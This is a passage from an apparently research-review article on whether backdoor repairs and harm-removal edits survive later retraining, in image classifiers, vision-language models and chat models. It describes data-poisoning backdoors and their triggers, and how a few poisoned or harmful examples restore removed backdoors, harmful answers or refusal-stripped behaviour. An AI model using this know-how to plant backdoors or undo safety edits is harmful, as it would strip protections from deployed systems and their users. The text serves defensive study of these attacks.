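- SSBA hides a different pattern in each picture.
- LC poisons only pictures that already belong to the attacker's target class, so their labels look correct.

The main experiment used a ResNet-18 network trained on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, 5% of which (about 2,500) were poisoned. The network was then repaired with one of five defences. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes. I-BAU searches for inputs that act like triggers and trains the network to resist them. FT-SAM fine-tunes towards weights where small changes barely raise the loss, and FST fine-tunes the network while shifting the features it relies on. BTI reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to give correct labels despite it.

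The five retraining passes used 1,000 pictures, of which one to ten had the trigger and the attacker's label. That is at most 0.4% of the number of poisoned pictures in the original attack. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for each attack after retraining, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Average ASR before retraining | BadNet, 5 poisoned | Blended, 1 poisoned | SSBA, 10 poisoned | LC, 2 poisoned |
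|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Repaired with the real trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

Before retraining, the repaired networks looked nearly as safe as the network that had never had a backdoor. Accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed between 91% and 95% after retraining, so an owner who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that the backdoor had returned.

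Min and colleagues report an average recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST across their experiments. These figures match the average final ASRs in their detailed results. The ASR was already one or two per cent before retraining, so the increases were slightly smaller, at about 80 and 84 points.

The backdoors also returned in two larger networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, with some exceptions. In ResNet-50, the BadNet backdoor reached only 17.9% after repair with I-BAU. When the attacker had poisoned just 1% of the original training data, the Blended backdoor stayed at 0.8% after repair with ANP, below the clean network's 2.8%. The paper's claim that every defence quickly fails therefore does not hold for every combination of attack, network and defence.

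### What the clean control rules out

The clean network learned almost nothing of the backdoor from the same poisoned pictures, so something in the repaired networks' weights must have made the backdoor easier to learn.

The comparison works only with very few poisoned pictures. Min and colleagues note that using ten BadNet pictures instead of five would have raised the clean network's attack success rate considerably, so they chose a small number for each attack.

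The second control, the network repaired with the real trigger, also kept a low ASR. The researchers had repaired it using correctly labelled pictures, with the trigger added to 10% of them. Its average ASR after retraining was 2.2%, slightly below the clean network's 2.7%, so the repair may have taught it to ignore the trigger as well as erasing the backdoor.

None of the paper's tables includes a control in which the model is retrained on 1,000 ordinary pictures with no poisoned ones. This matters most for Blended, where the final ASR was 55% to 100% after retraining with a single poisoned picture among 1,000. The poisoned picture probably caused most of the rise, but without this control the effect of the ordinary pictures is unknown.

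Min and colleagues and *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) both found that an attacker can sometimes exploit the remaining traces of the backdoor without retraining the model or otherwise changing its weights.

### The path back to the backdoored model

To explain why the backdoor returned so easily, Min and colleagues examined models on the straight line between the backdoored weights and the repaired ones:

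*W*(*t*) = (1 − *t*) × *W*_backdoored + *t* × *W*_repaired, with *t* between 0 and 1.

Fine-mixing uses the same kind of average to repair a model. Here the average shows how accuracy and the ASR change from one end to the other.

The error on ordinary pictures barely rose anywhere along the line between the repaired model and the backdoored one. The weights can move back along this line without making the model worse at its normal task, so ordinary pictures in the retraining data do little to prevent the backdoor from returning.

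Along the path, the backdoor fails on triggered pictures near the repaired model and works near the backdoored model. The defences differ in how far back the weights must move before the backdoor starts working again. With the usual defences, the ASR rose by more than 20 points at values of *t* below 0.5. With the repair that used the real trigger, the ASR stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture.

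Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary defences stop too early. These defences disable the backdoor but leave the model's weights close to ones at which it still works, so training on a few poisoned pictures can restore it. Repairing the model with the real trigger moves its weights further from the backdoored ones.

The evidence so far is a correlation between the shape of the path and the result of retraining. Retraining doesn't have to follow a straight line, and the repair with the real trigger differs from the other repairs in more ways than distance. A stronger test would be to deliberately push a model further along this path and see whether the repair lasts longer.

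### Path-Aware Minimization

Min and colleagues designed Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) to do this. It uses ordinary pictures and pictures with a trigger reconstructed by BTI, all with correct labels. If *W*₀ is the backdoored model's weights and *W* the current weights, each training step works as follows:

1. Find the direction back to the backdoored model, *d* = (*W*₀ − *W*)/‖*W*₀ − *W*‖.
2. Take a temporary step of length ρ in that direction, to *W* + ρ*d*.
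3. Calculate the gradient of the loss at this temporary point.
4. Return to *W* and update it with that gradient.

Suppose a model has two weights whose values are now (0, 0) and were (3, 4) in the backdoored model. The distance between these points is 5, so the unit vector towards the backdoored weights is (0.6, 0.8). With ρ = 0.5, PAM calculates the gradient at (0.3, 0.4) and uses it to update the weights from (0, 0).

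The backdoor is stronger at the temporary point, so the model may still make mistakes on triggered pictures there after it has stopped making them at *W*. Those mistakes produce a gradient that keeps changing the weights, whereas ordinary training would have almost nothing left to correct.

The table shows PAM's average results with 5% of the original training data poisoned. ResNet-18 is the network in the last two rows.

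| Setting | ASR after PAM | ASR after retraining | Clean accuracy, backdoored → PAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 2.2% | 4.6% | 94.6% → 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.2% | 5.0% | 94.1% → 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet-161 | 1.4% | 4.5% | 89.6% → 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 78.8% → 75.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 1.6% | 7.5% | 73.1% → 68.2% |

These repairs last far longer than those of the other defences, which supports the path-based explanation. Min and colleagues write that the average ASR after retraining is below 4.5% on all three datasets, but they report 7.5% for Tiny-ImageNet. On that dataset, the SSBA backdoor returned to 14.3%, compared with 2.7% in the clean control, and PAM lowered accuracy by nearly five points.

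The direction of the temporary step seems to matter. FT-SAM takes a similar step, but towards the nearby weights that raise the loss most. When the researchers combined FT-SAM with BTI's reconstructed triggers, the backdoors' success rates returned to between 92% and 100%.

The step length ρ also matters. For the Blended backdoor, the ASR after retraining was 33.3% with ρ = 0.1 and 2.7% with ρ = 0.5. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues used 0.5 for two of the attacks and 0.9 for the other two. An owner who doesn't know the attack can't choose ρ this way, so the researchers suggest choosing a ρ that keeps clean accuracy above a fixed limit, such as 92%.

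*Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports later retraining tests on a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention blocks. PAM's repairs lasted against BadNets, WaNet and IAD, but not reliably against Refool, SIG and Narcissus. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, had an average ASR of 12.5% after retraining, close to the 10.0% of an idealised repair. PAM still did better than the other existing defences, so the path explanation appears useful beyond the original networks. However, moving away from the backdoored weights with a reconstructed trigger does not protect against every attack.

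### Why fine-tuning on clean data can leave the backdoor in place

PAM starts from the observation that successful repairs can end too close to the backdoored model. Plain fine-tuning on ordinary data may not even get that far. In 2025, Wei, Liu and Zha, in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, followed the line from backdoored weights θ₀ to fine-tuned weights θ₁ and then continued past the fine-tuned model:

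θ(*t*) = θ₀ + *t*(θ₁ − θ₀), with *t* between 0 and 2.

They measured two losses. The clean loss is low when the model labels ordinary pictures correctly. The backdoor loss is low when the backdoor works, meaning that the model gives triggered pictures the attacker's label.

The researchers tested four attacks on a small ResNet and fine-tuned it on all the available clean data. For WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA, the clean loss fell between *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 while the backdoor loss stayed low. Fine-tuning had improved the model's performance on clean images but left it in the region where the backdoor worked. BadNets was the exception. When the researchers continued past *t* = 1, the backdoor loss rose and the attack success rate fell substantially, with little effect on clean images.

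Wei and colleagues explain the rise with an approximation near the backdoored weights. If those weights minimise the backdoor loss, its increase along the line is roughly

(*t*²/2) × (θ₁ − θ₀)ᵀ *H* (θ₁ − θ₀),

where *H* measures how sharply the backdoor loss curves around θ₀. Going twice as far therefore increases the backdoor loss about four times as much. The approximation holds only close to θ₀, and a real network may not follow it over the whole line.

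The result also depends on how the owner fine-tunes. In the paper's main comparison, which used only 5% of the training data, plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR to 17.1% for WaNet and 1.7% for Input-aware, but left it at 74.8% for SSBA and 96.1% for Blended. Fine-tuning can evidently work against some of the backdoors where it seemed to get stuck in the path experiment.

#### Moving the weights away deliberately

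The proposed remedy, Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), rewards the model for moving away from its backdoored weights as long as it still performs well on clean pictures:

minimise over θ: −distance(θₛ, θ₀,ₛ) + λ × max(0, clean loss − ε)

The subscript *s* marks the selected weights, here those in the linear layers. ε is the highest clean loss the owner will accept, and λ scales the penalty for exceeding it. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 10, a clean loss of 0.08 adds no penalty and a loss of 0.15 adds 10 × 0.05 = 0.5.

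The selected weights must also keep a fixed overall size. Otherwise, training could increase the distance by doubling every weight in the last layer, which would not change the order of the class scores and might leave the backdoor working.

On CIFAR-10, D3 reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 96.9% to 0.5%, compared with 38.9% for plain fine-tuning and 32.8% for ANP. It kept clean accuracy at about 92%. D3 also worked against backdoors trained to survive small changes to the weights. In the hardest version of this test, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 71% for BadNets and 82% for Blended, while D3 left less than 3% for both.

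The main experiments measure the ASR immediately after the repair, so they don't show whether D3 also resists retraining on poisoned pictures. Min and colleagues' results suggest that distance should help, but D3 rewards distance only in the linear layers. The convolutional layers below might still detect the trigger, just as the unedited early layers might after NEEDLE. PAM, by contrast, takes its temporary step in all the weights.

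### Preventing a return during clean retraining

An owner often has to train a repaired model on clean data to restore its accuracy, and the backdoor could return then without any new poisoning. Yang, Xu and colleagues proposed a method that prunes connections specifically to prevent this (*Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, 2026).

The method first finds the attacker's target class by applying the same unlearning step as reconstructive pruning and checking which class the damaged model defaults to.

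The owner then fine-tunes the original model to make that class harder to reach. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest one. For every clean picture from another class, the method adds the loss

max(0, target-class logit − highest other logit + 3).

If the highest other logit is 5 and the target-class logit is 3, the loss is 3 − 5 + 3 = 1. The loss reaches zero once the target-class logit falls to 2. A trigger then has to raise the target-class logit by at least three points relative to the others to change the answer.

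This stage also makes the model worse at recognising genuine pictures of the target class, so it needs further clean training. Before that, the owner compares the last layer's weights for the target class with their original values:

score for channel *j* = |weight after the first stage − original weight|.

A large change suggests that the channel helped connect the trigger to the target class. The owner sets the last-layer weights of the highest-scoring channels to zero and freezes them, so that training the rest of the model on clean pictures can't rebuild those connections.

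With about 1% clean data, the average attack success rate over nine attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell from 95.6% to 95.0%. On ImageNet, the average attack success rate over seven attacks fell from 94.2% to 0.7%. These rates are from after the clean retraining, so the backdoors had not returned by then.

The paper also directly compares the model before and after clean retraining. Towards the end of the first stage, the model misclassified 420 triggered pictures in the test set. After clean retraining, it misclassified 387 triggered pictures and 386 ordinary ones, so the backdoor showed no sign of returning in this example. However, the paper's main comparison of the method's components varies the losses and not the pruning, so it doesn't show how much of the backdoor would have returned without pruning.

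The paper claims that the method prevents reactivation "during subsequent training", but its main results support this only for training on clean data. The zeroed weights protect the model only while they stay frozen, and someone who retrains it on poisoned images could unfreeze them or teach the trigger through other channels.

### Poisoning a repaired vision-language model again

Most of the evidence above comes from small image classifiers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, tested repaired versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about pictures using an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter that connects them. The researchers poisoned the adapter's training data so that a trigger in the picture made the model write "you have been hacked lol".

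Their own repair, OrthoPurify, removes part of the weight difference. Singular value decomposition breaks each weight table's update into a list of directions, ordered by how much of the update lies along each one. OrthoPurify compares the ten strongest directions with those from a brief fine-tune of the original adapter on 64 clean examples. Directions that both updates share probably serve the ordinary task. OrthoPurify treats directions more than 50 degrees away from the clean update's as suspect.

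If the columns of *D* are the suspect directions, the repair is

repaired weights = backdoored weights − Δ*W* *D* *D*ᵀ,

where Δ*W* is the weight difference. For a single row of the update (3, 4) and a suspect direction (0, 1), the edit subtracts (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0). It therefore reverts the weights to their base values along some directions and keeps the rest of the fine-tuning.

OrthoPurify reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero for all six attacks on two models and two tasks. This result depended on which directions it removed. Removing the same number at random from the ten strongest left an average ASR of 37% to 71% on image captions, depending on the attack.

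After repair, the models were trained further on 10 to 500 poisoned examples, using the BadNet and TrojVLM backdoors. Models repaired with fine-pruning or with Lipschitz pruning, which removes channels with unusually large weights, reached a high attack success rate with as few as 50 examples. The rate rose much more slowly in models repaired with OrthoPurify.

| Repair | BadNet ASR before new poisoning | TrojVLM ASR before new poisoning |
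|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 0.6% | 3.7% |
| Lipschitz pruning | 59.8% | 50.6% |
| OrthoPurify | 0% | 0% |

Only the fine-pruning result clearly shows a backdoor returning after removal. Lipschitz pruning had left more than half of each backdoor's attack success rate in place, so the high rate after new poisoning is weak evidence of relearning.

Fine-pruning may have failed because it removed little of the original update along the suspect directions. The researchers measured how much of this part remained after each defence, using the sum of squared values. OrthoPurify left at most 17% of it, while the other defences left at least 93%. A model can evidently stop responding to the trigger even when almost all of this part remains.

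Yang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch after OrthoPurify. Their test doesn't establish this because it has no clean control. An adapter that had never contained the backdoor might have learned it even more slowly than the purified one.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tests a related edit, which projects a backdoor's directions out of a LoRA adapter. The repaired adapter had an attack success rate of zero. The researchers then merged it into the base model, attached a new adapter and trained that on five poisoned examples. After one pass, the attack success rate was 100%. Two controls, the base model and a model with a cleanly trained adapter, stayed at zero after the same training.

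The loss during that first pass was 0.40 for the repaired model, 2.27 for the base model and 3.02 for the model with the clean adapter. The repaired model was therefore already much closer to producing the attacker's answers, although it had never produced them when tested. OrthoPurify chooses its directions differently and may remove more of the backdoor, but showing that the backdoor returns more slowly than in other repaired models isn't enough to establish this.

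## Skills and harmful behaviour that return in language models

A backdoor is a narrow addition to a model, and an owner can often find a model that never had it. Skills such as recognising place names or writing harmful instructions depend on much more of what a model has learned, so an edit that removes one leaves much related knowledge in the weights, and later training can build on it.

### A pruned concept that moved to other neurons

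In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small language models to find names in news text and label them as people, places, organisations or other names. They then pruned the neurons most closely tied to place names, retrained the models on the same task and tracked which neurons responded to place names afterwards.

To rank the neurons, they compared each one's average activation on two groups of words:

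score = |average on place names − average on other words|

A neuron that averages 0.8 on place names and 0.1 elsewhere scores 0.7, while a more active neuron that averages 2.0 in both cases scores zero. The researchers then pruned the top-scoring half of all neurons, a far larger edit than B-TAP's.

The models were DistilBERT (66 million parameters), DistilGPT2 (82 million) and GPT-2. The paper gives GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion parameters but reports results for 12 layers, which fits the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million. The table shows F1 scores for all four kinds of name, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of the model's labelled names that are correct with the share of real names it finds. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

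| Model and neurons pruned | Before pruning | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained about 98% of its lost score in two epochs. DistilGPT2 had lost little. Pruning its place-name neurons did less damage than pruning random ones, so the ranking had evidently missed many of the neurons most important to the task. In DistilBERT, the effect of pruning wasn't specific to place names, as F1 fell by 95% for place names and by 96% for names of all kinds.

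#### Which layers took over

Lo and colleagues call a neuron salient if it ranks in the top half for place names. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the salient neurons fell from 22% before pruning to 9% after retraining, while the share in layer 4 of 6 rose from 14% to 20%. In DistilGPT2, the last layer's share fell from 26% to 8%, and layer 5's rose from 15% to 21%. The researchers conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers. GPT-2 only partly fits this conclusion, because its salient neurons spread more evenly over the layers but the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11%.

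The pruning itself explains part of the shift. It removed the salient neurons, and the last layers of the two smaller models had the most of them, so fewer neurons remained there to take over. The most salient neurons in the retrained DistilBERT were still in layers 5 and 6.

Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to related words. One neuron in DistilBERT's layer 5 originally responded most to words such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, the words it responded to most included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight, they included "Maltese" and "Malaysian", but also "Bronze" and "Egyptian" again, so the neuron had added place names to its earlier role. Pruning only the neurons most closely tied to a concept may therefore leave others that can easily learn it, although the researchers caution that the link between a neuron's old and new roles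 is loose.

#### What the recovery doesn't establish

The retraining used the full training set of 14,987 sentences, which contains more than 7,000 place names. DistilBERT originally learned the task from three epochs of such data, so regaining most of the skill in two epochs may be largely ordinary learning. The researchers could have tested this by pruning the same neurons from a DistilBERT that had never learned the task and training it for two epochs. The experiment shows that half of the neurons are enough to do the task, but without this control it doesn't show that traces of the old skill sped up the recovery.

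### Skills hidden under a thin wrapper

Fine-tuning can also suppress a skill without removing it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied this using artificial tasks, where they knew exactly what a model could do before fine-tuning.

One set of experiments used Tracr, a library that turns a short program directly into the weights of a language model. Suppose the program counts the letter *a* in a string, and fine-tuning teaches the model to count *b* instead. If every fine-tuning string has exactly two more *b*s than *a*s, the model can keep counting *a*s and add two. For a string with three *a*s and five *b*s, this gives the correct answer, 3 + 2 = 5. For a string with three *a*s and one *b*, it still gives 5, although the correct answer is 1.

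In general, if *f* is the original skill, the fine-tuned model computes

output = *g*(*f*(*x*)),

where *g* is the small change that fine-tuning has added. Here, *f* counts the *a*s and *g* adds two. Jain and colleagues call *g* a wrapper. When the original skill was relevant to the new task, fine-tuning usually produced a wrapper and left the skill underneath intact.

Three kinds of evidence support this account:

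- Pruning a few weights or neurons could make the model return to its old task and fail at the new one.
- A simple linear formula applied to the model's activations could still recover the old answer.
- Further training on some of the original data revived the old skill after only a few gradient steps.

The linear formula is the weakest evidence, because a model may contain information that it can't use to produce an answer. Pruning and retraining provide stronger evidence because they both bring the old behaviour back.

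The researchers found similar effects in small models that learned to count and index symbols in artificial strings, and in language models trained on simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models at much lower learning rates than in the original training, as is usual. A long fine-tune at a high rate might overwrite more of the original skill.

#### What wrappers mean for an owner

If an owner fine-tunes a model to stop using a skill, the skill may still be there, and a user who later trains the model on something related could accidentally bring it back. Safety training is also a form of fine-tuning, so Jain and colleagues warn that even training on an apparently unrelated task could undo it.

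But a harmful fine-tune may also be only a wrapper around the model's original abilities. If fine-tuning has taught a model to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse, it may still be able to refuse them. This would help explain why SafeMERGE could restore many of the medical assistant's refusals in seconds.

An owner can therefore expect better results from reverting a harmful fine-tune than from pruning a skill the model learned in its original training. Reverting the fine-tune brings back the model's original behaviour, which the owner wants, but a skill from the original training is part of that behaviour, so an edit has to remove the skill itself.

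### Retraining B-TAP models on harmful examples

B-TAP is meant to remove the skill itself by zeroing the weights scored as most responsible for harmful answers. Orgad and colleagues tested how well the removal lasts by fine-tuning their three pruned models, along with unpruned models, on 30 harmful requests and answers. They took these from a collection of deliberate attacks on a language model and checked by hand that the answers were harmful.

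Fine-tuning largely restored the pruned models' ability to write harmful answers, but many of the answers only looked like harmful responses and lacked the substance. StrongREJECT, the automatic classifier used in the earlier tests, often missed this difference. These are some of the paper's examples from Llama-3.1-8B, with and without prefilled opening words.

| Request | Prefilling | Score, unpruned | Score, pruned | What the pruned model wrote |
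|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide instructions | no | 0.84 | 0.73 | absurd advice, including a cup of tea |
| Suicide instructions, worded differently | yes | 0.95 | 0.80 | advice on privacy, ending before any method |
| A poem praising a genocide | yes | 0.36 | 0.47 | a poem condemning the genocide |

The unpruned model complied with all three requests. In the last row, the classifier gave the condemnation a higher score than the praise.

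The researchers therefore asked a second language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to a malicious person, excluding the opening words the attacker had supplied. With both fine-tuning and prefilling, the median rating was 9 for each of the three unpruned models. Pruning lowered the ratings for all three and increased the share between 1 and 4, so some of its effect evidently survived the new training.

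It might not survive a better attack. The researchers chose the learning rate that gave the highest StrongREJECT score on a separate set of requests. Since that classifier overrates answers with little substance, the search may have favoured training that restored the form of a harmful answer more than its substance. An attacker who chose the rate by how useful the answers were might recover more.

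Thirty examples can't contain the facts needed to answer requests about many different subjects, so most of the content must have come from what the models had already learned. The researchers likewise conclude that pruning impaired the models' ability to write harmful answers but left much of the knowledge in place. They didn't run a control with a model that had never learned harmful material. Such a model would be hard to build, because almost any large model learns some in its original training.

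#### Return after harmless training

Training on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions, also made the pruned models more harmful than before, though their harmfulness scores were still lower than the unpruned models'. The scores from before this training in the table come from the same collection of harmful requests, asked in plain English with no jailbreak.

| Model | Unpruned, before → after Dolly | Pruned, before → after Dolly |
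|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.026 → 0.300 | 0.004 → 0.036 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.088 → 0.204 | 0.011 → 0.083 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.095 → 0.224 | 0.013 → 0.153 |

Orgad and colleagues report a much smaller increase in the pruned models, which is true of Llama but not of the largest model. The largest model's score rose by 0.140 with pruning and 0.129 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. Its score was still lower with pruning than without.

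Training on Dolly may have caused the rise by exposing harmful ability that the pruning had missed, without the model relearning anything. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals, and the pruned 32-billion-parameter model had still shown much of its harmful ability when the researchers disabled refusal directly.

### Behaviour that returns while the edit stays in place

A removed behaviour can return through weights that the owner did not edit. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited five chat models to remove refusals or shorten answers, and then fine-tuned all the weights. Removing refusals is harmful, so the behaviour that returns in this experiment, refusal, is one that most owners would want.

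To remove refusals, the researchers used the simple edit that NEEDLE modifies, which subtracts the part of the output of a table of weights *W* that lies along a direction *d*. The direction *d* is the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless requests, scaled to length one. They removed this part fully in the three Llama models and adjusted the strength of the removal layer by layer in the other two models. To shorten answers, they strengthened the layers' output along a direction associated with brevity.

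They then trained the edited models in two ways. The supervised fine-tuning used 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a general question-and-answer dataset. The researchers estimate that about 0.1% of the answers, or roughly 260, are refusals. The reinforcement learning used conversation prompts, of which a similarly small share were harmful, and a reward model that gives harmful answers low scores. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that each model refused.

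| Model | Original | After edit | Edit, then supervised fine-tuning | Edit, then reinforcement learning | No edit, supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% | 98% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% | 79% |

On average, supervised fine-tuning undid 69% of the edit's effect on refusals, and reinforcement learning undid 2%. The edit still had some effect on SOLAR after training. Although the edited model then refused slightly more often than SOLAR had originally, the same training raised the unedited model's refusal rate even higher, to 79%.

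#### How much of the edit fine-tuning restored

The behaviour could have returned because fine-tuning put back what the edit had removed. To test this, Glass and colleagues calculated a recovery ratio:

recovery = (strength after fine-tuning − strength after edit) / (original strength − strength after edit)

Strength means ‖*d*ᵀ*W*‖, the size of the weights' component along the steering direction *d*. A ratio of zero means fine-tuning restored none of the strength that the edit removed, and a ratio of one means it restored all of it. If the edit lowers the strength from 10 to 0 and fine-tuning raises it to 0.1, recovery is 1%.

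Across 20 combinations of model, edit and training, the average recovery in the weights was 0.4%, and no run exceeded 2%. Even for refusals after supervised fine-tuning, where most of the behaviour came back, the average was 1.0%. Runs with more recovery in the weights did not show significantly more recovery in behaviour.

The recovery ratio compares sizes, so it could miss a change in the pattern of the weights. The researchers also calculated how much of the edit fine-tuning had cancelled, weight by weight. With *E* for the change made by the edit and *U* for the change made by fine-tuning,

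reversal fraction = −⟨*U*, *E*⟩ / ‖*E*‖²,

where ⟨*U*, *E*⟩ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose the edit changes two weights by (−3, 4). If fine-tuning then changes them by (0.3, −0.4), the fraction is 2.5/25, or 10%. If it changes them by (0.4, 0.3), the weights move just as far but the fraction is zero. In the experiments, the fraction averaged 0.09% and never exceeded 0.79%.

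These low figures make sense because fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly in any direction. The change averaged 1.2% of the original strength along the steering direction and about 0.55% along a random direction, so fine-tuning affected the steering direction more than most but came nowhere near restoring it. Removing a whole direction is a much larger change, which fine-tuning was never likely to reverse fully.

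The behaviour must therefore have returned mainly through another mechanism. Fine-tuning might have taught the model to represent refusal along a different direction, or to respond more strongly to signals that the edit had left intact. Glass and colleagues did not identify the mechanism, and they measured only the weight matrices through which the attention and MLP blocks write their output. Removing the same direction again after fine-tuning and checking whether the model still refuses would test whether its refusals still depend on that direction.

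The same could happen to an edit that removes a harmful behaviour. The behaviour could return while the edit is still present in the weights, and an owner who checks only for the edit could wrongly conclude that the model is safe. The behaviour itself therefore needs testing after any further training.

#### Relevant and unrelated training data

Glass and colleagues attribute the difference between the edits to the training data. OpenOrca contains some refusals, which directly oppose the refusal edit, but little that encourages long answers to requests for short ones. Across the five models, the average length of answers to such requests fell from 108 tokens to 61 after the brevity edit and rose only to 69 after supervised fine-tuning.

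The models varied widely around this average. Answers from all three Llama models stayed as short as the edit had made them or became shorter, while SOLAR's grew from 72 tokens to 128, slightly longer than before the edit. Nothing in the training data obviously opposed brevity, so a lack of opposing examples does not guarantee that an edit will last. Supervised fine-tuning might also have lengthened SOLAR's answers without the edit, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

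The researchers also did not train an edited model on OpenOrca with the refusals removed, so their explanation, that a few hundred refusals among more than a quarter of a million examples brought the behaviour back, is plausible but untested. If it is right, a harmful behaviour that has been removed from a model could return when a very small share of ordinary training data contains examples of it.

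The results don't show that reinforcement learning is generally less likely to undo an edit. The reinforcement learning runs used different data from the training they were compared with, and a learning rate one tenth as high. Reinforcement learning also rewards only answers that the model already gives, and the edited models seldom refused, so there were few refusals to reinforce.

### Relearning tests compared

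The table collects relearning tests on language models with edited weights. It includes three backdoor repairs from earlier sections because they used few examples or had a clean control. The figures measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the edits.

| Edit | Later training | Before → after training | Clean control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of DistilBERT's neurons pruned (Lo and colleagues) | 2 epochs of 14,987 sentences | F1 0.034 → 0.915 | none |
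| B-TAP on three chat models (Orgad and colleagues) | 30 harmful examples | harmful answers largely returned, often with less substance | none |
| B-TAP on three chat models (Orgad and colleagues) | 1 epoch of ordinary instructions | harmfulness 0.004–0.013 → 0.036–0.153 | none |
| Refusal direction removed from five chat models (Glass and colleagues) | 262,144 general examples, about 260 of them refusals | refusals 6% → 61% | none |
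| Refusal direction removed from five chat models (Glass and colleagues) | about 420 steps of reinforcement learning | refusals 6% → 7% | none |
| Modules replaced in a sentiment classifier (Tong and colleagues) | 0.1% of the poisoned training data | ASR 3.8% → 11.9% | 4.1% → 9.5% |
| Backdoor directions removed from an adapter (*Suppression Is Not Erasure*) | 5 poisoned examples | ASR 0% → 100% | 0% → 0% |
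| OrthoPurify on a vision-language adapter (Yang and colleagues) | 10 to 500 poisoned examples | ASR rose from 0%, more slowly than after other repairs | none |

Orgad et al. and Glass et al. both gave unedited models the same training as the edited ones. The unedited models still had the behaviour that the edit was meant to remove, so the comparison shows how much of the edit's effect lasted, but not whether the edited models relearned the behaviour faster than a model that had never had it would learn it.

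Both tests with a clean control involve backdoors, and they give opposite results. The edited model ended close to the control after modules were replaced, but far above it after backdoor directions were removed.

Researchers could also run a control for refusals. Llama 3.1, for instance, comes in a base version without instruction and safety training, which could be trained on the same general examples with the same 260 or so refusals. If the base version still refused few harmful requests while the edited chat models refused most of them, the chat models must have kept something that made refusing easier to relearn. The control would not be perfectly clean, because the base version's original training text may have included refusals.

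## Whether removal reaches cases that were not tested

An edit that survives retraining may still work only on cases like the ones an owner used to find the weights. A new case can differ from those in four ways, and an edit that handles one kind of difference may not handle another.

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The trigger | The owner removes insults that follow the word "BadMagic", then tests insults that follow a false date |
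| The behaviour | The owner removes insults, then tests a backdoor that causes refusals |
| The domain, meaning the subject or language | The owner removes help with malware, then tests requests for hate speech |
| The model or the training method | The owner repairs a Llama model, then tries the same method on Mistral or on a backdoor that an attacker planted differently |

BD-VAX worked for new triggers but mostly failed when the behaviour changed from insults to refusals. It left more of the refusal backdoors in the larger Llama than in the smaller one. In *ToxScreen*, removing MLP layers weakened refusal backdoors more than negative-tone ones.

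When researchers report success on several models, they have usually repeated the whole procedure on each one. This tests whether the method works across models, but not whether an edit made for one model works on another. A mask that selects weights in one model would rarely work on an independently trained model, because their individual weights don't correspond. The trigger vectors that Abdelraheem and colleagues moved between CLIP models are an exception, but those models all started from the same weights.

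### Weights shared between kinds of harm

Orgad and colleagues used B-TAP to test whether removing harmful behaviour in one category also reduces it in others. They sorted harmful requests into five categories: malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech. For each pair of categories, they pruned weights using requests from one and tested the model on requests from the other.

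The two sets could not share any requests. A request for malware that steals personal data, for example, counts as both malware and a privacy violation, so the researchers left it out of that pair. They also skipped any pair with fewer than 50 pruning examples, because pruning with so few often damaged the model's general ability.

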